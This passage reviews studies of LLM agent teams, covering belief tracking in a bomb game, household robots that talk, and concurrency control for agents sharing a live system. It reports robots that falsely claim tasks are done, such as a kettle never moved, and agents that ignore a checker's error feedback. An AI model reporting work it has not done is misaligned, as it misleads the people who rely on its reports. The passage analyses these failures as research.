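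The experiment didn't test GPT-4 with its full history and no belief list, so it can't show whether written beliefs are better than a longer memory or only make up for a short one. Later evidence favours the second explanation. In *ABBEL* (2025), agents that acted only from a written belief state generally did worse than agents with the full history. The belief-state agents corrected a false belief when an observation contradicted it, but sometimes they had already wasted turns by then. The agents in the bomb game could also see the last two rounds, so the comparison isn't exact.

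Newer models still have trouble when they can see only recent rounds and aren't required to take notes. *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) introduces another bomb game for three agents, one that can't hear, one that can't speak and one that can't see. In one set of puzzles, a light flashes a series of colours, and the number of flashes of one colour determines which wire to cut. The agents see only the last three rounds, so they have to restate the running count before the early flashes disappear. Each of the seven models solved fewer than half of these puzzles.

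To test whether teamwork was the problem, Li, An and Du gave a single GPT-5.6 Luna agent every view, the manual and the cutters. It succeeded at least 96% of the time on the easier versions of the other puzzles, but 44.4% of the time on the easier counting puzzles, the same rate as the team of three. When it failed, it either cut a wire while the light was still flashing or counted from a history that had lost the first flashes. The 2023 belief list avoids part of this problem by requiring an update every round.

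Its starting template, though, has no entry for rooms that an agent has searched and found empty, even though knowing this helps a team decide where to look next. The printed template also omits the hallway between Rooms 3 and 8 that the game's instructions describe, so an agent that trusted it would go through Room 0 and take two moves instead of one. The template also can't show that an agent is fairly sure of something, whereas later belief texts state a degree of certainty.

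### Knowing what teammates know

After each action, Li and colleagues asked the agent whether it knew the result, whether a teammate knew it, and whether the teammate knew that the agent knew it. Human annotators who could see the whole record judged the answers. They considered whether the teammate was in the room, had been there before, or had received a message about it.

| Correct answers about | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with belief list |
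|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent knows | 79.0% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| What a teammate knows | 41.9% | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| What a teammate thinks the agent knows | 11.6% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

The list helped least with the last kind of question, perhaps because it has no entry for what teammates believe. The correct answer was also sometimes a matter of opinion. For example, when Alpha failed to reach Room 8, annotators had to judge what Charlie would conclude from Alpha's message and location. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's household robots allow a more direct comparison, because the experimenters record what each robot has seen and heard.

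*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules instead of annotators to determine what each agent should believe. A simulator of household tasks records what each of two agents observes and which messages it receives, and an agent's correct belief stays the same until that agent receives new evidence. The model being tested reads the whole story, including events that one of the agents missed, and states what each agent believes. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99.4% of these beliefs right, GPT-6.1 Sol 94.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 71.2%. Claude correctly identified 91% of the beliefs that matched the true state and 64% of those that were out of date. When an agent had no information about an object, Claude recognised this only 48% of the time.

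This task differs from the bomb game, where an agent never sees the whole story. Yin and colleagues also tested whether correct beliefs help a model coordinate the two agents. When they supplied these beliefs, the number of tasks completed out of 40 rose from 22 to 30 for Qwen3.5-27B but fell from 38 to 37 for Claude and from 2 to 1 for Qwen3.5-9B. In separate questions, Qwen3.5-9B had used the supplied beliefs to choose where an agent should look for an object and was right 216 times out of 218. But in 35 of the 40 coordination tasks, it never assigned either agent anything to do, so the accurate beliefs couldn't help the team.

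### The same game on larger maps

Gama, Diguet and Ranasinghe (2026), in *When LLM Agent Teams Fail at Topological Spatial Reasoning Under Partial Observability*, kept the three agents and five bombs but increased the number of rooms to as many as 100. Every agent received the full map as text at every turn and kept a belief list, so only the bombs and their sequences were hidden at the start. The limit was 100 rounds on every map, and a run that failed to defuse all the bombs counted as 100 rounds. These are the results for o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, with the number of actions the three agents could take per room under this limit:

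| Rooms | Score | Rounds | Valid actions | Available actions per room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 13 | 93.8% | 60 |
| 8 | 90 | 14 | 97.2% | 38 |
| 16 | 90 | 20 | 98.8% | 19 |
| 53 | 83 | 79 | 95.3% | 6 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 | 90.3% | 3 |

The older o3-mini's score fell from 90 points with five rooms to 63 points with 53 rooms. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 80 to 7, but only 13% of its actions on the larger map were valid, so it was failing at the more basic task of producing valid actions.

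The paper doesn't state the number of runs. Two perfect scores and one score of 70 would produce exactly the average and spread reported for o4-mini with 53 rooms, so the drop from 90 to 83 may come from a single run that missed 20 points. The drop to 20 with 100 rooms is much too large for one such run to explain.

Gama and colleagues conclude that agents on large maps become less able to "maintain consistent world models", and they attribute this to partial observability, limited messages and time pressure. But the experiment varied only map size. They also suggest that o4-mini and o3-mini failed mainly at planning routes from a long text, which is a different problem because an agent can know where every bomb is and still take a bad route.

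The fixed limit of 100 rounds could account for many of the unfinished runs. On the 53-room map, o4-mini needed about 1.5 rounds per room, and at that rate a 100-room map would take 150 rounds. If the map has many dead ends, visiting every room can take nearly 200 of the team's 300 actions. The agents also have to inspect the bombs, cut nine times and bring the right cutters together. The limit is a less convincing explanation for a score as low as 20, since a team with two thirds of the time it needs might be expected to defuse more bombs, but most of the points may come late in a run because agents have to find the bombs first. Running a central planner like the one in the original experiment would have shown what score was possible within the limit.

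Models also have difficulty with large maps when nothing is hidden and they have no teammates. In *GraphOmni* (2025), o4-mini found the shortest path about 69% of the time in networks of 50 to 100 points. In *GraphWalk* (2026), o4-mini answered 59 of 120 questions correctly when the prompt contained a network of 100 points, but only 5 when the network had 500 points. Models with tools for moving through the network step by step handled large networks better. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was tested at low reasoning effort. It correctly answered about 98% of yes-or-no questions about whether one point could be reached from another, but only about half of the multiple-choice questions. The team's low scores could therefore reflect poor map reading even if its beliefs about the bombs were accurate.

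The high share of valid actions doesn't show that the agents understood the true state of the game either. An agent learns from the game which rooms are next to its own, so it can make a valid move without knowing where it is going. Song and Cai found a similar problem on the airline service desk, where agents took permitted actions while their overall picture of the situation was wrong.

The simulator stores the true state and every agent writes down its beliefs, so Gama and colleagues could test their explanation directly by comparing the two after each round and counting the wrong, missing and invented entries. If the written beliefs stayed accurate while the score fell, the cause would have to be route planning, coordination or the round limit.

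## Two household robots that talk to each other

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür wanted to find out whether conversation gives two household robots a shared picture of a house or only makes them look coordinated. They tracked what each robot had seen and what it had heard about from its partner. This came closer to comparing the agents' written beliefs with the simulator after every round, which nobody did in the bomb games.

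### The house and the two message channels

The underlying benchmark, *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), is a set of 100,000 household tasks in 60 simulated houses. Some tasks require steps in a certain order, such as clearing the candles off a table before bringing the plates. A program checks each run against a list of conditions, such as "the cup is on the table". The run succeeds if it meets all of them, and otherwise gets partial credit for the share it meets.

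One robot is a simulated Spot, a four-legged machine with an arm, and the other is a humanoid. Both can carry things, but only the humanoid can clean, fill, pour or switch on an appliance. A separate copy of the language model controls each robot. Each robot has a private graph of what it has seen, arranged as a tree from the house down to rooms, furniture and objects. Neither can read the other's graph, so each relies on the other's messages for information about rooms it hasn't visited.

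Dongre and Hakkani-Tür tested two message channels. With *costed* messages, a robot sends a message instead of taking a physical action. With *free* messages, a robot can send one alongside an action, and the software adds it to the text its partner receives at the partner's next decision. Their poster lists a limit of 2,000 simulator steps per run, while their paper lists 10,000. The higher figure is more plausible, because one run they describe lasted 6,869 steps.

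### Measuring what the robots share

Suppose Spot has seen the kitchen, the table, a cup and a plate, and the humanoid has seen the kitchen, the table and a lamp. They have two things in common out of five, so the overlap of their observations is 0.4. Spot then sends the message "The cup is on the table". The novelty of a message is

$$\frac{\text{things it mentions that only the sender has seen}}{\text{all the things it mentions}}.$$

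The humanoid already knew about the table but not the cup, so the novelty is 0.5. The humanoid adds the cup to its belief set, and the overlap between the two robots' belief sets rises to three out of five.

Spot's next message is "I'll move the kettle, the backpack and the vase". Neither robot has seen any of these. The humanoid has now heard of all three, so the measure adds them to the humanoid's belief set but not to Spot's.

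| Moment | Overlap of observations | Overlap of beliefs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any messages | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| After the message about the cup | 0.400 | 0.600 | +0.200 |
| After the message about the kettle | 0.400 | 0.375 | −0.025 |

The last column is the alignment gap, the part of the overlap that comes from messages. The gap would stay at +0.200 in the version that leaves out things neither robot has seen.

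The definitions largely determine whether each version is positive or negative, so only the sizes of the effects are informative. Mentioning an object that at least one robot has seen can't lower the overlap, so the version that excludes objects neither robot has seen can't be negative. An object that neither has seen lowers the overlap unless both robots receive a message about it.

It's also odd to assume that the humanoid believes the kettle exists but that Spot, which has just promised to move it, does not. If Spot's own messages also counted, the robots would share six of eight things, an overlap of 0.75. Talking about unseen objects would then appear to make the robots' beliefs more alike.

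### Fewer conflicts and fewer finished tasks

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür count a conflict when both robots choose the same action on the same target. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Channel | Success | Average share of task completed | Conflict rate | Messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 75.5% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Costed | 52.9% | 71.6% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Costed, with encouragement to talk | 47.1% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 4.2 |
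| Free | 41.2% | 52.0% | 22.4% | 13.4 |
| Free, with more encouragement | 39.2% | 41.0% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

Talking nearly eliminated conflicts, but the robots finished fewer tasks. The time spent on messages can't be the main reason, because success was lowest when messages took no time.

The number of tasks behind these figures is unclear. The paper's text gives 100 and the table's caption gives 80, but a success rate of 70.6% is impossible with either 80 or 100 runs. All five success rates are multiples of 1/51, and no other denominator up to 100 fits them all. If there were 51 tasks with one run each, the costed channel would have reduced successes from 36 to 27.

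Success also fell for the two other models, by 37 percentage points for Claude Haiku and by 5 for Mistral Large. The paper reports that the decline was statistically significant for every model ($p<0.01$). That can't be right for Mistral Large if there was one run per task. Five points over 80 tasks is a net loss of four tasks, which would happen by chance at least one time in eight. The evidence that talking does harm therefore comes only from the two Claude models.

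Successful runs complete the whole task, so we can use the average partial credit to work out how far the failed runs got. Without messages, failed runs completed about 17% of the task on average. With costed messages, they completed about 40%, which suggests that many of these teams did useful work and then stopped too early. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe runs in which one robot reports that a phase of the task is complete, the other confirms it, and both stop planning. On the same tasks, robots without messages kept working and finished.

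Without messages, the robots kept going after the same things. This wastes effort, but it may help the team, since one robot can finish what the other failed to do. A low conflict rate can mean either that the robots have divided the work well or that one has stopped because it believes the job is done.

The overlap of observations has a similar weakness. It was 0.92 for silent robots and 0.67 with costed messages. Robots that split up see fewer of the same things than robots that follow each other around, so the lower figure may be a sign of better teamwork.

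Counting messages lowered the overlap further, from 0.67 to 0.51 with costed messages and from 0.65 to 0.61 with free ones. With mentions of unseen objects excluded, counting messages raised the overlap by 0.19 when they were costed and by 0.06 when they were free. Costed messages therefore passed on a fair amount of real information, even though the team's results got worse.

### The kettle that nobody moved

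In one run with free messages, the robots came to share a false belief. Their task was to move an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, one after another, and then put all three on a chair in the dining room.

At the first step, Spot announced that the kettle was already in the entryway, while the humanoid correctly reported that it hadn't found a kettle. At the second step, the humanoid instead confirmed that the kettle task was done, and Spot reported that it couldn't move the kettle because it didn't know the kettle's location. The humanoid then wrongly corrected Spot, and after several more reversals both accepted that the first phase was complete.

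By step 8, both robots had reported searching several rooms for the lamp, although they can hardly have left the room they started in. They agreed to skip the lamp and then the backpack. At step 13, Spot reported that the entryway contained nothing except the kettle "that was moved there in Phase 1". The humanoid later announced that it had picked up the kettle and was placing it on the chair. The team scored zero, whereas robots that did not talk to each other had completed 83% of the same task.

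Dongre and Hakkani-Tür add that the simulated house never contained a kettle. This is hard to reconcile with the silent robots' 83%, since much of the task depends on the kettle. Either way, the score of zero means the robots never put the kettle where they said they had.

Both robots made the observation that contradicted the claim, but at different moments, and each time the other robot's message outweighed it. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' failed runs, the record contained evidence against an error, but the agents rarely acted on it. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) reports the same problem in puzzles for pairs of GPT-4o agents with different information. In one conversation, both agents declared a match although the puzzle's checker had reported an error. Across 400 conversations, ignoring such feedback was one of the clearest signs that a pair would fail.

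The alignment gap can't detect what happened to the kettle. The software looks for the simulator's labels, such as "toy_food_1", but these robots mostly wrote ordinary phrases such as "the electric kettle". Even if the software recognized those phrases, the belief sets could include the kettle but not the false claim that it was in the entryway, because they omit locations.

### Plans counted as hallucinations

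When messages had a cost, the robots mentioned things by label 511 times. In 337 of those mentions (66%), neither robot had seen the thing mentioned. Just 59 mentions (12%) told the receiver about something only the sender had seen. When messages were free, the shares were 65% and 8%.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür call the first group "hallucinated" in most of the paper and "hallucinated or forecasted" on the poster. The second description is better because the instructions name objects that the robots still have to find. A sensible first message would be "I'll look for the kettle, you look for the lamp". This message divides the work and makes no false claim, but it has a novelty of zero, and the measure counts both objects as hallucinations.

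The opposite happened in a run that Dongre and Hakkani-Tür present as a success for dialogue. The robots had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. Spot put the pineapple on a counter and asked the humanoid to place the toy food beside it. Three simulator steps later, Spot reported that the toys were next to each other. According to the record, neither robot had yet seen the toy food, so the report was almost certainly false when Spot sent it. Its novelty was 0.67, higher than that of the request before it. Despite the false report, the run earned full marks, compared with 33% for silent robots.

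The count also misses many references. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, reread 60 messages. It found 206 references, 168 of them to objects neither robot had seen, while the label search had found 63 references in the same messages. The label search found 73% of the references in costed messages but only 15% in free ones. This explains why the table of mentions lists fewer for the free channel (375) than for the costed one, although the robots sent more than three times as many free messages. The true share of references to unseen objects is therefore probably above two thirds, but nobody knows how many of those references were false.

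The software already labels each message by type, such as plan, status report or confirmation. Checking only the status reports and confirmations against the simulator would separate false claims from plans.

The labels do show one problem with letting robots send messages without giving up an action. Their status reports mostly repeated what both robots already knew, because the robots kept sending nearly identical reports. When each message took the place of an action, the robots had a reason not to repeat themselves, and their reports were about as likely to mention something the partner didn't know as something both knew.

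### How much could talking have helped?

Other experiments on PARTNR suggest that if robots shared everything they saw perfectly, they would mostly work faster rather than complete more tasks. Chang and colleagues compared two robots under separate control with two robots controlled by a single model that had both robots' information. The separately controlled robots completed 73% of tasks and needed 3,295 steps on average, while those under the single model completed 74% and needed 2,298.

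Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, replaced conversation with an exact exchange of data. Whenever two agents are in the same room, the software gives each of them the correct position and condition of every object that either one knows about. They tested this on 1,000 tasks:

| Model | Success without exchange | Success with exchange | Steps without exchange | Steps with exchange |
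|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9% | 54.3% | 4,214 | 4,914 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 76.9% | 3,056 | 3,041 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4% | 79.9% | 4,118 | 3,081 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 3,857 | 2,951 |

The exchange made the two strongest models about a quarter faster without changing their success rate. Even when Llama-3.1-70B knew where everything was from the start, it succeeded 76.9% of the time, compared with 77.5% in its best condition without that knowledge. Missing information about objects therefore slows the robots but causes few of their failures. Since conversation could do little to raise the success rate in Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's experiment but could lower it considerably, success alone is a poor measure of whether the robots exchanged useful information.

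The smallest model did worse when the agents exchanged data, although all the data were correct. The software doesn't mark which data came from the partner, and Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't connect newly appearing objects with its partner's activity. When the agents could also see what their partner was doing, the same model's success rate rose to 62.3%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because seeing the partner's activity may help in other ways.

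In another experiment, Szlatincsán and colleagues told each agent to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. The agents exchanged no messages, but again they duplicated less work and finished fewer tasks. Success fell in 15 of 16 comparisons, for example from 82.3% to 75.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, and the share of unnecessary work fell in 11. A likely reason, they say, is that an agent leaves a job undone because it expects its partner to do it. An agent can thus come to believe that a job has been done when it hasn't, even without hearing a false report. They suggest treating such predictions as guesses to check by observation.

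### Learning when to talk

Zhou, Gan and Cherian, working separately from Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, also added conversation to PARTNR. Their benchmark, PARTNR-Dialog, has an action called Talk, which sends a message to the other agent. Their paper *LLawCo* (2026) compares silent agents with three existing ways of organising conversation. RoCo agents hold three rounds of discussion at the start and then work in silence. CoELA agents draft a message at every decision and then choose whether to send it. CommPARTNR agents can choose to talk whenever they choose an action.

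The fourth method in the comparison, LLawCo, trains the model to follow rules drawn from its own failures:

1. The model reads the reasoning from failed runs and writes down why each one failed.
2. It condenses these reasons into at most five rules, or "laws", such as "Talk when necessary" and "Wait for partner".
3. It goes through the successful runs and keeps those that follow the laws.
4. For each action in these runs, it writes a justification based on the most relevant law.
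5. Further training teaches the model to produce such justifications and actions itself. It also has the laws in its prompt when it works.

| Model | Silent | RoCo | CoELA | CommPARTNR | LLawCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 52% | 51% | 49% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73% | 66% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59% | 56% | 42% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 64% | 69% | 62% | 70% | 74% |

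Without the training, talking agents did worse than silent ones in nine of twelve comparisons. This supports Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's main result with different models and software. But talking helped Qwen-3-14B, the newest model in the table, under two of the three untrained methods, so it doesn't always hurt performance. None of these conversation experiments includes a leading model from late 2026.

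With LLawCo, talking agents beat silent ones on three of the four models and needed fewer steps on all four. The paper reports an average gain of 4.5 percentage points over the strongest talking baseline, measured against CommPARTNR. The average gain is about 3.8 points over the best of the three untrained methods for each model, and about 2.3 points over silent agents.

The silent agents are an imperfect baseline, though. The figures for silent Llama-3.1-70B are identical to those of Chang and colleagues. Their standard set-up also gives the robot everything the human agent perceives, according to Szlatincsán and colleagues. That silent team already had some of the information that conversation is supposed to provide, so the comparison may understate how much talking can help.

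However, LLawCo agents had extra training and the silent agents didn't. Chang and colleagues had already trained a silent Llama-3.1-8B on successful runs by the 70B model, and it reached 70%, compared with 57% for the same small model with LLawCo. Learning from a stronger model is easier than learning from your own runs, but the result shows that training can help a great deal without any conversation. Training a silent agent the same way as LLawCo would show how much of the gain comes from better conversation.

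Zhou and colleagues' tests with Qwen-3-14B suggest that the laws matter. Without them, success fell from 74% to 67%, below the 70% of untrained CommPARTNR agents. Human-written laws did almost as well as the learned ones, at 73%, and repeating the whole procedure gave success rates of 72% to 74%. The number of laws also mattered, with success falling to 68% with three laws and 67% with ten.

The improvement doesn't come simply from talking less. Llama-3.1-8B sent about half as many messages with LLawCo as with CommPARTNR, but Qwen-3-14B sent slightly more (1.6 per run instead of 1.2). On another benchmark, the laws strongly affected whether the model spoke at all. It chose to send a message in 55% of test situations without laws and in 92% with them. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the law "Begin with a Plan" with "Prioritize Immediate Action", the rate fell to 19%.

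Under one learned law, "Track State Accurately", agents must keep an accurate record of where objects are and what condition they are in. Zhou and colleagues measured success, steps and messages, but didn't compare the agents' statements with the simulator's state. Agents that follow this law may have fewer false beliefs, or they may only divide the work better. Hernandez and Wilson added instructions aimed at the failures they had found, including poor checking and ignored feedback, and success in their puzzles rose from 60.5% to 70.5%. They added all the instructions at once, so their result also leaves open how much of the gain came from checking claims against the puzzle.

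## Agents working at the same time on one live system

A team can lose track of the true state even without a false report like the one that misled the household robots about the kettle. Every agent may read correctly and invent nothing, but one can then change something that another has already read. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a case of this on a live computer cluster.

### A repair and a copy

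The cluster ran on Kubernetes, software that keeps programs running across a group of machines. For each service, Kubernetes stores a record called a deployment, which specifies the container image (a packaged version of the program) and the number of copies to run. A faulty update had put the wrong image on three services, named geo, profile and reservation. Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the right image. Agent B had to prepare a "canary" for geo, a trial copy that would later receive a small share of real traffic. This meant reading geo's current image and creating a new deployment with that image.

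| Time | Event | What is now out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A lists the deployments and finds three with the wrong image | Nothing |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image, which is still the faulty one | Nothing |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary with that image | A's list, which lacks the canary |
| 8.2 s | A restores the right image on the three services | A's list, and B's reading of geo's image |

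Both agents reported success. All three services had the right image, but the canary had the faulty one. This triggered no alarm because no copies of the canary were running yet, so the problem would have appeared only when the next release sent real traffic to the canary.

Both readings were correct when the agents made them but out of date within seconds. Lyu and colleagues conclude that neither agent made a reasoning error and that a stronger model would have done the same. The second claim is doubtful, because A's final check listed the canary and A decided it was outside the incident, although its task was to find every affected deployment. A more careful agent might have looked at the canary's image. B had no similar opportunity, because nothing prompted it to read geo's image again.

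### Serializability

A run by several agents is *serializable* if there is some order in which they could have worked one after another, with each agent seeing what it saw in the actual run and the system ending in the same state.

If A goes first, B copies the repaired image, and if B goes first, A finds four faulty deployments instead of three and repairs them all. The canary ends up with the right image either way, so the recorded run matches neither order.

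Database researchers can test whether a run is serializable without trying every order. They draw an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first must have come earlier. B read geo's image before A changed it, so B must come before A. A listed the deployments before B created the canary, so A must also come before B. These arrows form a loop, so no order satisfies both. A run without a loop is always serializable.

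Two common precautions would not have helped. One is to have agents change different things, but A and B already did. A changed existing deployments, and B only created a new one. The other is to give each agent its own copy of the system and merge the copies afterwards. But nobody can copy a live cluster with its traffic, and even then, checking for overlapping changes during the merge would have found none.

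### Old values in a transcript, and slow agents

The software around an agent normally only adds to its transcript, so an old value stays there after the true value has changed. Developers have reason to design agents this way because a model can reuse its earlier computation on unchanged text. The agent learns of the change only if it reads the value again or the software reports the change.

Databases have long used two methods to keep simultaneous work serializable. With *two-phase locking*, a program locks everything it reads or changes and keeps the locks until it finishes. Other programs can read what it has only read, but they can't change it. With *optimistic concurrency control*, programs work without locks, and the database checks at the end whether anything a program read has changed. If so, the program starts again.

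Locking data and restarting after a conflict both suit work that takes milliseconds. An agent may reason for minutes between reading a value and acting on it, so its locks can block other agents for minutes, and a restart can discard minutes of work. Agents also read a lot of data, for example by searching a whole code repository before changing one file, which makes conflicts more likely.

Lyu and colleagues repeated the canary case with both methods. With locks, the agents blocked each other after about 16 seconds. A couldn't change geo because B had locked it, and B couldn't create the canary because A had locked the list of deployments. The software cancelled B's work, and B had to wait and then start again. With restarts, B finished its task before the software detected the conflict, and about 32 seconds of work was lost.

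Restarting also requires software that can hold back an agent's changes until the final check. But a change to a live cluster takes effect immediately, and the agent has to see the effect to choose its next step.

### Notify and repair

CoAgent is software that sits between the agents and the system they work on. It relies on the ability of a language model to work out whether a change affects its plan. The procedure is as follows:

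1. Before the agents start, CoAgent puts them in a fixed order.
2. Each tool declares what it reads and changes, and comes with a way to undo its changes where one exists.
3. When an agent reads a value, CoAgent hides any changes made by agents that come later in the order.
4. An agent's changes normally take effect immediately. If an agent later in the order has already read the old value, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to that agent's context. The agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the steps that depended on the old value.
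5. If two agents' changes to the same thing arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent corrects this itself, if necessary by undoing the later agent's change and reapplying it after the earlier agent's.
6. Actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or making a payment, wait until all earlier agents have finished.

In the canary case, A came first. When A repaired geo, CoAgent notified B, which read the image again and corrected the canary with one command. B finished this repair 6.4 seconds after A's change and kept the rest of its work.

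A small example shows why the order has to be fixed. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are both 8. Agent A must set $x$ to half of $y$, and agent B must set $y$ to half of $x$. If A goes first, the result is $x=4$ and $y=2$. If B goes first, it is $x=2$ and $y=4$. If they work at the same time, both read 8 and write 4, which matches neither result. Notifying both agents of every change would make things worse, because each would keep setting its own variable to half of the other's latest value forever. If A comes first in a fixed order, only B receives notices. B learns that $x$ is now 4, changes $y$ from 4 to 2, and stops.

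Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks, with ten runs per pair for each method. Five pairs involved office work in a simulated company, and five involved faults in a live cluster. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model. In the table, speed and token use are averages over the ten pairs, relative to agents working one after the other.

| Method | Time in the canary case | Canary's final image | Speed | Tokens |
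|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 50.2 s | Right | 1 | 1 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Faulty | About 1.5 | About 1 |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Right | 1.04 | Higher |
| Restart on conflict | 63.7 s | Right | 0.93 | 1.83 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Right | 1.4 | 1.15 |

Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended in a state that the two agents could have produced by working one after the other, in either order. CoAgent's success rate was within about 5% of that of agents working in sequence, and it kept most of the speed gained by working at the same time. The researchers wrote a second task to conflict with each existing task, so the 13% figure measures how much damage conflicts do when they occur, not how often they occur in ordinary use. Every test involved only two agents.

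### When an agent misjudges a notice

The paper proves that a run with CoAgent is serializable under three assumptions. Each agent must be able to complete its task when working alone. Every action must go through a tool whose declared effects are correct. An agent that receives notice of a change must correctly judge what the change affects and repair exactly that.

The last assumption failed in 5 of the 100 trials, when the notice arrived but the agent misjudged whether it mattered. With so few trials, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. Even a low rate could become a problem for a large team. If 20 notices each carried an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one misjudgement would be 64%.

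Still, these agents used new evidence far better than those in Wang and colleagues' study, though the gap is partly due to that study covering only failed runs. The form of the evidence may also matter, since a CoAgent notice identifies what changed, gives the new value and arrives just before the agent's next decision.

Because of its assumption about tools, CoAgent has no record of changes that a human operator makes directly to the cluster, and it sends agents no notice of them. The same happens when a customer cancels an order while a service agent is working on it. CoAgent corrects stale views caused by its own agents' changes, but agents must still check the system again to discover changes from outside.

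Agents often work through a command line, where they can do almost anything without declaring it in advance. CoAgent therefore includes a separate agent that writes suitable tools on request and is allowed to read the system but not change it. Over 71 cluster tasks, it built 25 tools. Agents with these tools solved 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for agents with an ordinary command line. This gain is weak evidence about stale views because, as Lyu and colleagues explain, the tools gave the agents hints from earlier tasks. For example, a tool for listing a service's ports was a hint to check the ports.

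### Refusing outdated changes

A simpler approach is to refuse any change that an agent bases on an outdated reading. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system that does this for programming agents that share one folder. STORM gives each file a version number and records which versions each agent has read. When an agent tries to save an edit, STORM checks every file the agent has read, including those it isn't editing. If any file has changed since the agent read it, STORM refuses the edit and tells the agent which files changed, and the agent tries again.

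STORM doesn't need a model to decide whether a reading is out of date, but it also rejects edits after irrelevant changes, such as a new line in a log file.

The same rule would have caught the faulty canary, provided the list of deployments counted as a file. STORM would have accepted B's canary at 6.1 seconds, because geo's image had not yet changed. It would have refused A's repair at 8.2 seconds, because B had changed the list. A would then have reread the list and found the canary. But B would never have learned of the problem, because STORM reports changes only to agents that try to write.

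Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 Python libraries from which the benchmark's creators had removed the code inside the functions. A manager agent divided the work among up to four others. The table shows the average share of each library's tests that the finished code passed.

| Model | Single agent | Separate copies, merged later | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
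| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

With all three models, STORM did better than merging separate copies, but it beat a single agent only with Claude. When Liu and colleagues counted all the tests together, which gives large libraries more weight, STORM beat the single agent with every model. The single agent had 100 steps, while each team member had 80 per assignment and the manager had another 50, so some of the team's advantage on large libraries may come from having more steps.

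Larger teams produced better code but also more conflicts. Raising the limit from two programming agents to eight increased Claude's average from 71.3% to 87.1%. The share of edits accepted, estimated roughly from the manager's reviews, fell from 81.2% with a limit of four agents to 67.1% with a limit of eight.

STORM's agents use a special editor that records what they read. Khan's (2026) *S-Bus* needs no such editor because it works out what each agent has read from the agent's ordinary web requests. Suppose two agents fetch a database description that specifies PostgreSQL, and a third agent then switches the project to SQLite. The first two would write a migration script and tests for the wrong database. S-Bus recorded what they fetched, so it refuses their work until they have read the new description.

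Within a single step, the requests revealed only 26.1% of the shared texts that agents referred to. Agents had probably fetched much of the rest earlier and still had it in their transcripts, since a log of the whole session contained 99.8% of the references they reported. At least 32% of the reported references were to texts the agents had not really used. These false reports don't reduce coverage of the real references, nearly all of which must still be in the log, though Khan puts the true coverage below 70% because of them. True coverage also depends on how often agents relied on a text without reporting it, which is unknown.

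Khan also found that reading outdated material can be harmless. In 600 runs where each agent wrote its own text, a language model judged the results equally coherent whether the agents had read current or outdated material. When all the agents wrote to one shared text, the judge found contradictions in every run with S-Bus and in 85.6% of runs without it. Without S-Bus, later agents overwrote much of what earlier ones had written, which removed some of the contradictions.

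### But large teams already work

The success of much larger teams seems to count against these worries. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes two teams that wrote computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents completed the first such proof in 11 days, while a researcher occasionally set priorities. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

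The agents' first attempts failed because, after some early progress, they "quickly lost track of the project's state" and stopped working together effectively, according to Anthropic. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of mathematical statements. An agent can split a difficult statement into smaller ones, and other agents can look up which pieces still need a proof.

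*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where a proof may rely on statements that nobody has proved yet. The platform marks a statement as proved once every statement its proof relies on has been proved. Agents can't edit a statement after posting it, so they have to correct a mistake by posting a new statement.

This rule removes the kind of stale view that caused the canary trouble. An agent's copy of a statement can't become outdated, because the statement never changes. Only its status changes, once, from open to proved or disproved. An agent with an old status may waste time on a finished piece, but it can't make a false theorem count as proved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a harmless case of an old status from the end of the run. One agent had a reading about two minutes old in which the last step was still open. A new query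 showed that the step was proved, and the agent checked the platform again before drawing a conclusion.

Lean protected the team from false claims as well as outdated ones. An agent can't make Lean accept a wrong proof by announcing that the proof is finished, whereas a household robot could wrongly convince its partner that the kettle was in place.

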